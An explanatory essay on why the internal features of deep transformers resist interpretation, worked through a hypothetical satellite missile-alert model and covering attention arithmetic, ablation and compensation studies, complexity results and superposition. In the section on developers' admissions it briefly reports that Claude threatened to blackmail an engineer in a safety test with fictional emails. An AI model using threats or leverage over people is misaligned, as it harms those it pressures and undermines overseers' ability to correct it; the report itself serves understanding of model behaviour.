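# Why the internal features of deep transformer models are hard to interpret, and what that means for high-stakes use

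## What it means to call a model opaque

Researchers call a machine-learning model opaque when people can see its inputs, outputs and all of its internal numbers but still cannot explain why it gave a particular output. The field that works on this problem is called interpretability. Much of its recent work concerns transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017 that now underlies nearly all large language models and many systems that classify images. Engineers write the code that trains and runs a transformer, but training produces the rules it uses to tell one image from another, in the form of billions of unlabeled numbers.

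Suppose an early-warning centre uses a transformer to check satellite images for missile launches. The model scores one image at 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a launch is more probable. The duty officer asks the developers what in the image the model reacted to. They can give her the score and a file of the model's 8 billion weights, but they do not know whether the model reacted to an exhaust plume, sunlight on a metal roof, or a fault in one line of the scan. A wrong guess in either direction could do great harm.

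### From pixels to a score

The developers know every arithmetical step between the picture and the score. Say the picture measures 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The transformer cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 1,024 patches of 768 numbers each. A matrix multiplication turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the picture. Every later layer reads from and adds to each patch's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

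A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between patches. For each patch it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, and it compares the query of patch $i$ with the key of every patch $j$ to get a set of shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

$d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The block weights each patch's value vector by its share, sums the results, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the output to patch $i$'s running vector. A real layer does this many times in parallel. A bright streak in one patch can therefore change the vector of the patch below, where there is a concrete pad.

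The MLP block then computes $x + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$ separately for each patch's vector $x$. $W_1$ expands the vector to 16,384 numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and $W_2$ reduces the result back to 4,096 numbers. Each of the 16,384 intermediate units is a neuron. After 40 such layers, the model averages the 1,024 vectors, takes the dot product of the average with a final row of weights, and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. This description omits only a few rescaling steps.

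The network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the entries of $W_1$, $W_2$ and the other matrices. They are set during training and are then the same for every picture. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular picture. A model of the size just described has about 8 billion weights and 655,000 neurons. Each neuron takes a separate value for every patch, so a single image produces about 671 million neuron activations. The officer wants to know how those activations, given those weights, led to the output of 0.94.

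Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They start with random numbers, run labelled images through the network and compute a loss, which measures how wrong the score was. For an image with a real launch, the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score, so a confident miss produces a large loss. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which each of the 8 billion weights should move to lower the loss, moves them all slightly that way, and repeats the process. The loss doesn't reward legibility, so a network that detects plumes with one neuron and a network that spreads the same detection over ten thousand do equally well if their scores agree.

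The network learns to represent certain properties of its input, called features, and uses them in later computation. No one chooses or labels these features. Researchers disagree about whether each feature has its own neurons or, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, many features are represented by overlapping directions in activation space.

### Why the developer has no answer

Jenna Burrell, writing about learning algorithms in 2016, traced their opacity to three sources: firms and states keep things secret, most people lack the training to read code, and optimisation in many dimensions does not match the way human beings reason. All three can keep the officer from learning whether the model reacted to a plume. The contractor may refuse to show her the weights, and if he relents, she may not know what a matrix is. Publishing the weights and teaching her linear algebra would help with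 the first two problems but not the third. Even the developer, who has the weights and wrote the code, cannot answer her question.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel quotes Burrell on this mismatch and limits her analysis to opacity that even skilled people cannot overcome. In one real example, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, considered using deep learning to sort collisions. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting step discards all but 100. Nobody could reconstruct why the new algorithms kept some events and dropped others, and some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare".

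In the Harvard Gazette's *A beautiful puzzle*, Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models, prefers to call such a system a glass box rather than the usual "black box," because its weights, numbers and geometry are all visible: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." That describes the missile model well. Its developers can see that neuron 9,021 in layer 23 has an activation of 3.7 for the patch with the bright streak, but they have no idea what that value means.

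The same image also describes a goal. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties the current interest in opacity to the ideal of a "glassbox" AI. A system can be glass in Fel's sense today and still be far from that ideal.

### What would count as understanding

Whether developers understand their model depends on what "understand" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized papers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. People who claim to understand a model may mean that they know how they trained it, can predict its behaviour, can explain one of its outputs, or know the whole mechanism. The officer is asking for an explanation of one output, which she could still lack even if she had a perfect record of the model's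 training and evidence of its excellent past performance.

The developers know every line of the training procedure. But Creel points out that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and knowing the first does not bring knowledge of the second. Even the knowledge of training is incomplete, according to Lipton. Training a linear model can be proved to converge on a unique solution, but he saw no comparable theory for deep networks, and no guarantee in advance that the method would work on a new problem. Even if the developers took the officer through the whole training run, image by image, she would be no closer to choosing between the plume and the roof.

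Testing a model on labelled images kept out of its training lets an officer predict how often it will err on similar images. Lipton adds that trust may also depend on which cases the model gets right. Handing over control isn't expected to make results worse if the model errs only where people also err, but someone should keep monitoring a model that misreads images any analyst would read correctly.

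A model can also predict an outcome well without explaining how it comes about. Creel gives an example from political science, Ray Fair's 1978 model, which predicts that the party in power will be re-elected when the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but by itself it does not show how a strong economy leads people to vote for that party.

When the officer asks about one output, he or she wants a cause, meaning some property of this image without which the score would have been low. The developers can find part of the answer by blacking out patches of the image and running the model again. If the score drops sharply when they cover the bright streak, they know where the evidence was, but not whether the network represented the streak as exhaust, as glare, or as some regularity no one has a word for.

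Human analysts are opaque too, which is a fair objection to demanding a complete account of a model's mechanism, but a much weaker objection to demanding a reason that can be checked. Lipton notes that people have none of the transparency critics demand of networks, and that the reasons people give are post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without describing the mechanism. The officer cannot inspect her analyst's brain, but if the analyst points to a plume and the shadow it casts, she can check both claims against the picture. Discussing the legal right to an explanation, Lipton suggests that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable propositions and give people some way to contest them. If the officer receives only a 0.94, she has nothing specific to contest.

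Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is vague, but the missile model is clearly not simulatable. Applying its weights alone takes about 8 trillion multiplications per image. A person doing one every second without stopping would need roughly 260,000 years.

Any kind of model becomes harder to follow as it grows, so Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A big enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also describes a standard called decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A pixel meets this standard, but a weight of 0.0137 in layer 23 does not. Even the weights of a small linear model can mislead, because the association between vaccination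 and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, once argued that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel disagrees, because a reader who had checked every step might still not see how the steps interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed. She says speed isn't the problem, since even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch, and anyone can read the log afterwards. She applies this to a network that classifies an image. If the network is small enough, one can trace every neuron's response, layer by layer, but it remains unclear why the network classified the image correctly.

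Creel's own proposal divides transparency into three forms, and the missile case shows why she insists that they come apart:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. For the learned part of the missile model the developers lack it.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how code realises the algorithm. They have a good deal of this, since the program that runs a transformer is short and they wrote it. It still deserves checking. Cosmologists found real coding errors in two standard software packages only when they compared the results of the two.
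- Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its hardware and its data. Creel's example is the balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. A satellite sensor could plausibly suffer something similar, and in that event the answer to the officer's question would lie outside the network's learned rules altogether.

She also argues, against Humphreys and Lipton, that a person can follow one path from input to output without understanding the system, because that path may be an easy one, such as the path that leads straight to an error message. Even if the developers explained tonight's alert completely, they would not know how the model will respond to tomorrow's image.

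Humphreys also supplied the definition of opacity that recurs in this debate, though his paper was about computer simulations rather than neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them, given the kind of creature he or she is. On this account, opacity depends on the person and the time, so the same model can be opaque to the officer and less so to the developer, or opaque now and less so in ten years.

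The kind of opacity a model has depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. If every multiplication in the missile model is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to human beings, and no research programme will change that. But if a few dozen features and the links between them would account for the score, the model is opaque only at present.

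Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody would find temperature or turbulence by reading it. Physicists already have these higher-level concepts for water. Interpretability researchers are looking for equivalent concepts inside networks and do not know whether they exist.

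Schliesser's restatement of Humphreys' notion fits the officer's case better. He describes it as the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey the steps from input to output in a timely manner. Even a good explanation is no use to the officer if the developers need six months to produce it. In his wording, the output is also already known to be true, useful or otherwise desirable, but the officer is still trying to find out whether the 0.94 is right.

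### What developers and researchers admit

The people who build the largest models say they do not understand them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected several such statements in 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that April that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Sam Altman of OpenAI told a 2024 summit in Geneva that his company had "certainly" not solved interpretability. Axios concluded that the companies don't know exactly why or how their models work.

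That claim is too broad, because the companies know the training procedure and every arithmetical operation. An incident from the same column shows more precisely what they lack. During a safety test with fictional emails, Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. Anthropic had the weights and the input but could not fully explain why the model produced that output. The officer likewise lacks an explanation for a single output, though in a different setting.

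Such admissions of ignorance run against a seller's ordinary interest, which makes them more credible. But Anthropic has a research team devoted to the subject and told Axios that the team had made "significant strides", so it has some reason to present the problem as both serious and solvable. The admissions are also too general to show how much of a given computation anyone can trace.

Academic researchers with no model to sell use similar words. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes of AI that "we hardly understand how it works", and proposes using physics and neuroscience to study it. He evidently expects that to help, and the "yet" at the end of Fel's remark about the glass box also suggests that understanding may come. In the passages quoted here, neither researcher nor either chief executive claims that models are opaque in Humphreys' stronger sense, in which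 human beings could never know what they would need to know.

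## Why the computation cannot be read off the weights

For some networks the weights do answer the officer's question. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, multiplies the result by $W_2$, and does nothing else. Then

$$W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)\,x$$

and the single matrix $W_2W_1$ does the work of both. Take $W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and $W_2 = (3 \;\; {-1})$. Their product is $(3 \;\; 5)$, so the output is $3x_1 + 5x_2$, and raising $x_1$ by one adds 3 whatever $x_2$ happens to be. A stack of forty matrices collapses in the same way, and so does a stack of a thousand. If the missile model worked like this, its developers could multiply the matrices together once and look up how much each pixel adds to the score. They might still wonder why training had settled on those numbers, but each pixel would have one fixed effect, the same for every image.

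Transformers are not linear, and it takes very little non-linearity to destroy this convenience.

### Two inputs and two neurons

A common non-linear function in neural networks is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

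If each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), there are only four cases.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Turning $x_1$ on raises $y$ by 1 when $x_2$ is off and lowers it by 1 when $x_2$ is on, so no single number describes the effect of $x_1$. Averaging the two effects gives zero, which would suggest that $x_1$ is irrelevant, although switching it always changes $y$.

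Let $x_1$ stand for a heat signature and $x_2$ for a cloud edge. In a clear sky, the heat signature raises the launch score by 1. Beside a cloud edge, it lowers the score by 1, which a network might reasonably learn from training images in which sunlit cloud looked hot. (The toy network is not a usable detector, because it also gives a cloud edge without heat a score of 1.) If the officer asks whether the heat counted for or against a launch, the answer depends on whether there was a cloud edge. Yet the heat signature enters both neurons with a weight of exactly +1, and that weight does not show that the heat's effect on the score can change sign.

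This network is easy to understand because it outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. Non-linearity alone doesn't make a network unreadable, but it means the explanation has to be a rule about combinations of inputs instead of one number per input. With two on-off inputs, the rule fits in a table of four rows, but with thirty, the table has more than a billion. A much shorter rule may exist, but researchers would have to find it.

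### What depth adds

For a given input, a ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its sum along unchanged. As long as the same neurons stay on, a network made of ReLU layers is linear and its matrices collapse into one as before. In the toy network, with $s = x_1 + x_2$, the output is flat while $s$ is below 0, rises one for one until $s$ reaches 1, and falls one for one after that. An analyst could therefore take one image, note which neurons are on, and compute the exact matrix that a ReLU network of any size applied to it.

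That matrix applies only until a neuron switches on or off. A layer of 16,384 neurons has $2^{16{,}384}$ conceivable on-off patterns, a number with 4,933 digits. Many cannot occur (the toy's second neuron never comes on without its first), and real images produce only a tiny fraction of the rest, but there are still far too many to list and inspect.

Stacking layers multiplies the number of straight pieces in the graph. Between $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, the graph of the toy network is a tent, with one straight piece going up and one coming down. Doubling its output and feeding that into a second copy of the same two neurons gives a graph with two tents and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so twenty copies, with 40 neurons in total, produce 1,048,576. In a network with a single layer of neurons, each neuron can add at most one bend, so it would need over a million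 neurons to produce the same graph. This construction is known in deep learning theory as the tent map, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes it in its treatment of how deep and shallow networks differ. Gradient descent may never find anything like it, but the construction shows that a few dozen weights can encode far more behaviour than a reader would guess from looking at them one by one.

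Weights in later layers are also hard to interpret because they apply to numbers that earlier layers produced. A first-layer weight applies to something people know, such as the brightness of a pixel, but a reader can't understand a weight in layer 23 without knowing what the previous 22 layers did.

Attention also makes the computation depend on the input image, and would do so even if every neuron in the network were linear. Each patch takes in information from other patches in shares that add up to 1. For example, a launch-pad patch might compare its query with the keys of three other patches and get scores of 2 for a bright streak and 0 for both a roof and a piece of sky. The streak's share is then $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1)$, or 79 percent. If a cloud edge drifts into the sky patch and raises its score to 4, the streak's share drops to $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + e^4)$, about 12 percent, although neither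 the streak nor any weight has changed. The weights determine how the network computes these shares, but the shares themselves are computed anew for every image.

Finally, a layer can use the output of any earlier layer, because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless something later cancels it. Layer 30, for example, can use what layer 2 wrote. The missile model has 80 blocks, two per layer, which makes 3,160 pairs in which the earlier block could affect the later one. A signal can pass through each block or bypass it, so there are $2^{80}$ possible routes from the input to the score.

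Most of those routes may not matter. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model with 7 billion parameters, cites earlier work on image classifiers with the same additive design, which found that the effective routes are mostly short and that layers often do not depend on one another. The study also found that the language model's layers were fairly loosely coupled, in that disabling one attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged. An analyst who knew in advance which routes were idle could ignore them, but these findings came from experiments on running networks, not from reading the weights.

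### Why size is a problem here

A standard transformer layer whose vectors have length $d$ contains four attention matrices of $d \times d$ weights each, for the queries, keys, values and output. Its MLP block has two more, with $4d^2$ weights each:

$$4d^2 + 2 \times (d \times 4d) = 12d^2$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, each layer has about 201 million weights. A model with 32 layers, the depth of the one McGrath and colleagues studied, has about 6.4 billion weights and $32 \times 16{,}384 = 524{,}288$ neurons. The missile model has eight more layers, for a total of 8 billion weights.

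Current models modify this design. The four open language models examined in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) all use gated MLP blocks, which add a third matrix. Each neuron's activation in these blocks is the product of two numbers computed from the input. A ReLU network is linear until a neuron switches on or off, but in a gated neuron the effect of one input varies continuously with the others.

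A weight file is hard to interpret because the meaning of each weight depends on other weights. Size alone would not make it so. A large city's telephone book may have a million entries, but a reader can find one without reading the rest, and it means the same thing whatever is printed on the other pages. A weight file has neither property. For example, replacing the $-2$ in the toy network with 0 leaves the weights on $x_1$ unchanged, but turning $x_1$ on now always raises the output by 1.

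The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's 16,384 neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Even the size of a weight can be arbitrary. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2)$, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, so a large weight doesn't prove that a connection is important.

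McGrath and colleagues point out that it also remains unclear whether the proper unit of study is the neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in activation space. Without knowing the proper unit, a researcher can still study a network of two neurons by trying every combination, which takes a minute, but this is impossible with half a million interacting neurons.

Physicists use a method called renormalisation to decide which details to ignore. It averages over fine structure and then adjusts the simplified theory until it still predicts the large-scale measurements. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to develop a similar method for neural networks. They argue that existing interpretability tools handle scale poorly because each imposes its own resolution, which may or may not match the finest structure the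 network has learned. Physics has natural measures of scale, such as distance and energy. Networks have several candidates, including context length and the amount of noise in the data, but there is no agreement on which to use. Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a finished method, and they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. Until such a method exists, a developer who simplifies the missile model has no general way to bound the error from the omitted details.

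### Removing one part at a time

Developers who cannot read the weights can still experiment on the running model, usually by ablation, which means disabling a component and observing how the output changes. They can set the component's output to zero or replace it with its output on an unrelated input. If disabling a neuron hardly changes the missile model's score, the neuron seems to matter little.

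McGrath and colleagues tested that reasoning on Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, with 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. First, they calculated its direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds directly to the score of the predicted word. This calculation is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Second, they disabled the layer and measured how far the word's score fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer might also disrupt the layers after it.

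When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, later layers partly compensated. In one example, after they disabled attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Certain late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The effect appeared even though Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training and that had earlier been suggested as the cause.

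Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller components, the individual attention heads that work in parallel within an attention block, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. A simple case from their paper shows how compensation can arise without anything resembling repair. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Disabling the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3. An experimenter who looks only at that fall will underestimate the early component's contribution by 70%.

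Rushing and Nanda found that models of several families and sizes compensated for a removed head, but only partially and very unevenly. A model might compensate heavily for a head on one word and barely for the same head on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. Part of the effect came from rescaling the residual stream before the final readout, a step that most analyses treat as a technicality. Removing a component that points the same way as the rest makes the vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller length magnifies everything that is left. They roughly estimated that rescaling offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but advise against treating that figure as precise. They concluded that compensation probably had no single clear explanation.

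Ahmad and colleagues dispute this in a preprint from October 2026. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model they found a "core" of just one or two neurons that carried between 53 and 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. Then, instead of deleting the core's signal, they turned it down by degrees. They write the dose as $\lambda$, which is 1 when the core is untouched, 0 when it sits halfway between its values for the true and the false statement, and $-1$ when it has the value for the opposite statement. Over this range the contribution of a later component $r$ came close to a straight line:

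$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The line's steady slope means that the component responds to the core all the time, even in the intact model. A backup that stayed idle until the core failed would instead have a flat graph that turned upward at some point. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight, and they explain compensation as the release of a pressure that was always there. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

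The evidence for the line is fairly good, since fits on three doses predicted the results at two intermediate ones with a median error of 9 percent of each component's response range. But it covers only one task, with the answer read from one word, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because their weights pointed to words like "true" and "false". They attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda did. The figures are hard to compare because removing a component tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping in the opposite value does not necessarily do so. The counterweight account may be right for verdicts about facts without explaining everything that happens in ordinary text.

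From the weights alone, Ahmad and colleagues could list the words that each component promotes or suppresses, but these lists did not establish how the component affected the verdict. Some components with clear truth words on their lists had no effect in the intact model, and others worked against the correct answer. Comparing the direction a core neuron writes in with the directions later components read from predicted which of those components would respond most strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, but not whether they would help or hinder. The researchers needed interventions to establish any component's function.

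When parts are tested one at a time, a small change in the output is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Suppose the developers disable neuron 9,021 in layer 23 and the launch score moves from 0.94 to 0.91. The neuron may be idle, or it may be the main plume detector, with later components making up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance. Finding the important parts of a network only requires sorting components into those that matter and those that don't, and importance is so unevenly spread that even a badly underestimated component will often be sorted correctly. They grant that borderline components can be misclassified, and that compensation can be complete on narrow sets of inputs. McGrath and colleagues also raise a conceptual difficulty, which they do not resolve. If one layer produces an answer and another would have produced it in the first one's absence, it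 isn't obvious which of them is responsible.

Disabling components in groups would reveal more of the dependencies that disabling them one at a time misses. If either of two plume detectors is enough to raise the alarm, the alarm stops only when both are disabled. But the missile model has about 215 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour may depend on groups of hundreds, so there are too many combinations to test them all.

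### How hard the search is in theory

We can use complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, to judge whether a better search method would avoid this trial and error. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. People can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

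In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to questions about inputs. They compared linear classifiers with ReLU networks, both with on-off inputs and a yes-or-no output.

| Question about one decision | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
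| Are there $k$ inputs that guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear classifier, one can rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the decision and take the top $k$. This works because each input has one fixed effect, which is not true in the toy network. $\Sigma_2^p$ is a class of problems believed to be harder than NP, in which even checking a proposed answer is hard. To check a developer's claim that twelve patches guarantee the launch alert, someone has to rule out every possible picture in the remaining patches that would cancel it. #P is the corresponding class for counting problems. Exact counting is no easier for linear models than for ReLU networks, but good approximations exist for linear models and, under standard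 assumptions, not for ReLU networks.

The proofs use the fact that ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates. The second neuron of the toy network is an AND gate, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only when both inputs are on, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is a NOT gate. A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle, so a method that could answer these questions for every network could also solve every puzzle. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further unproven assumption and for networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the fewest changes that reverse a decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

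Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, sets of connected neurons that carry out a particular behaviour. They asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. This problem is NP-complete for a single input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input is also NP-complete. These problems remain hard for shallow networks and under all five kinds of approximation they considered.

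Adolfi and colleagues also found that some questions are easy to answer. A program can quickly find a circuit that reproduces one output, along with one neuron that the circuit needs, if the rest of the circuit is allowed to contain unnecessary neurons. It can also quickly find neurons that respond to one set of images and not to another. Compensation raises the question of whether an output survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group, and checking this is feasible if the group is small. Adolfi and colleagues think these results explain the mixed record of existing circuit-finding programs, which remove components one at a time and keep whatever seems to matter. Such a program runs in polynomial time, so it probably doesn't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits that include unnecessary components.

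The missile model may still be readable, because hardness results concern the worst case. If the usual conjectures hold, no fast method works for every network, but the networks used in the proofs are built to encode logic and graph problems. Gradient descent on satellite images may well produce something more orderly. Engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems because the cases that come up in practice have exploitable structure, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that their single-input circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability, a logic problem for which good practical solvers exist. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for which the computation needed grows only with about the square of the number of locations it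 compares in the model. Unless the conjectures are wrong, no method that fast can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network, but a developer may be content with a somewhat larger one.

Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have a helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some might, but in 2025 they judged that the evidence so far was against it. Ahmad and colleagues later found that one or two neurons carried over half of the true-or-false verdict in their models, which is a small piece of evidence for such structure.

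## Whether a model's neurons and features are tangled

If every feature in the missile model had its own neuron, the developers could answer much of the officer's question by labelling neurons. They would run thousands of images through the model, note which ones made each neuron active, and label it accordingly, for example "exhaust plume" or "sun on metal". After an alert, they could check which labelled neurons had been active. For several years, many interpretability researchers believed this could not work because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, one of the people who had established that view wrote that he had misread the evidence.

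### Features as directions

A property of the input counts as a feature only if the network uses it in later computation. Suppose a researcher can calculate from the activations whether the satellite took a picture in the morning, but no later layer uses this information. The network then contains information about the time of day but doesn't have a feature for it.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. A layer of 16,384 neurons produces 16,384 numbers for each patch, and one can picture that list as an arrow. On this hypothesis the arrow is a sum of feature arrows $f_i$, each scaled by the strength $c_i$ of its feature:

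$$a = c_1f_1 + c_2f_2 + c_3f_3 + \dots$$

A stronger plume makes the plume arrow longer, and a plume beside a cloud edge is represented by the sum of the two arrows. Some properties need more than one number. The sun's compass bearing goes round in a circle, so a network would need at least two dimensions to represent it. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still count such representations as linear, as long as they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

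The simplest direction is that of a single neuron. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect networks to favour single-neuron directions. The residual stream has no such function, so nothing singles out any of its 4,096 axes.

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, and found many neurons that each had one clear meaning. Some respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers established this by drawing artificial curves, checking that straight lines and sharp corners had little effect, and rotating pictures until one curve neuron stopped responding and the next started. They also set weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

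Other neurons looked much less tidy. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Let $p$ be the strength of a plume and $g$ the strength of glare, and take two neurons with activations

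$$A = 2p + g, \qquad B = p + 2g.$$

Each neuron responds to both features, but a later layer can recover the plume exactly as $(2A - B)/3$ and the glare as $(2B - A)/3$. A researcher who studied the neurons as a pair would therefore find two separate features. If these two neurons also had to carry a third, independent feature, the features would be in superposition, and no linear formula could recover all three exactly.

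A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept it tracks. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a neuron that tracks it activate when a gas warms up and also when two gases mix, and conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied networks small enough to work out by hand. Such a network takes a list $x$ of feature strengths, squeezes it into fewer numbers, and tries to give the original list back:

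$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, $W$ has five columns, each a two-dimensional vector representing one feature. One good arrangement points these vectors at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Multiplying by $W$ adds up the vectors of the features that are present, and multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of that sum with each of the five vectors. If every vector has length 1, its dot product is 1 with itself, $\cos 72° = 0.309$ with its two neighbours, and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ with the other two. Setting every entry of $b$ to $-0.309$ cancels the amount that a single feature adds to its neighbours' outputs.

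If only feature 1 is present, its output is $1 - 0.309 = 0.691$. Its neighbours get $0.309 - 0.309 = 0$, and the ReLU sets the negative scores of the other two to 0. The network recovers the right feature, but its output is too small.

Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both present. Each gets $1 - 0.809 - 0.309 = -0.118$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both appear absent. Feature 2 is absent, but its arrow lies between theirs, so it picks up 0.309 from each and gets $0.309 + 0.309 - 0.309 = 0.309$.

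| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | feature 1 at 0.691 |
| 1 and 2 | features 1 and 2 at 1.000 |
| 1 and 3 | feature 2 at 0.309 |

If feature 1 represented a plume, feature 2 a gas flare and feature 3 a cloud edge, a launch beside a cloud would register as a faint gas flare. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay introduction to the subject, describes the same kind of confusion, in which "dog" and "heart" together might be mistaken for "apple".

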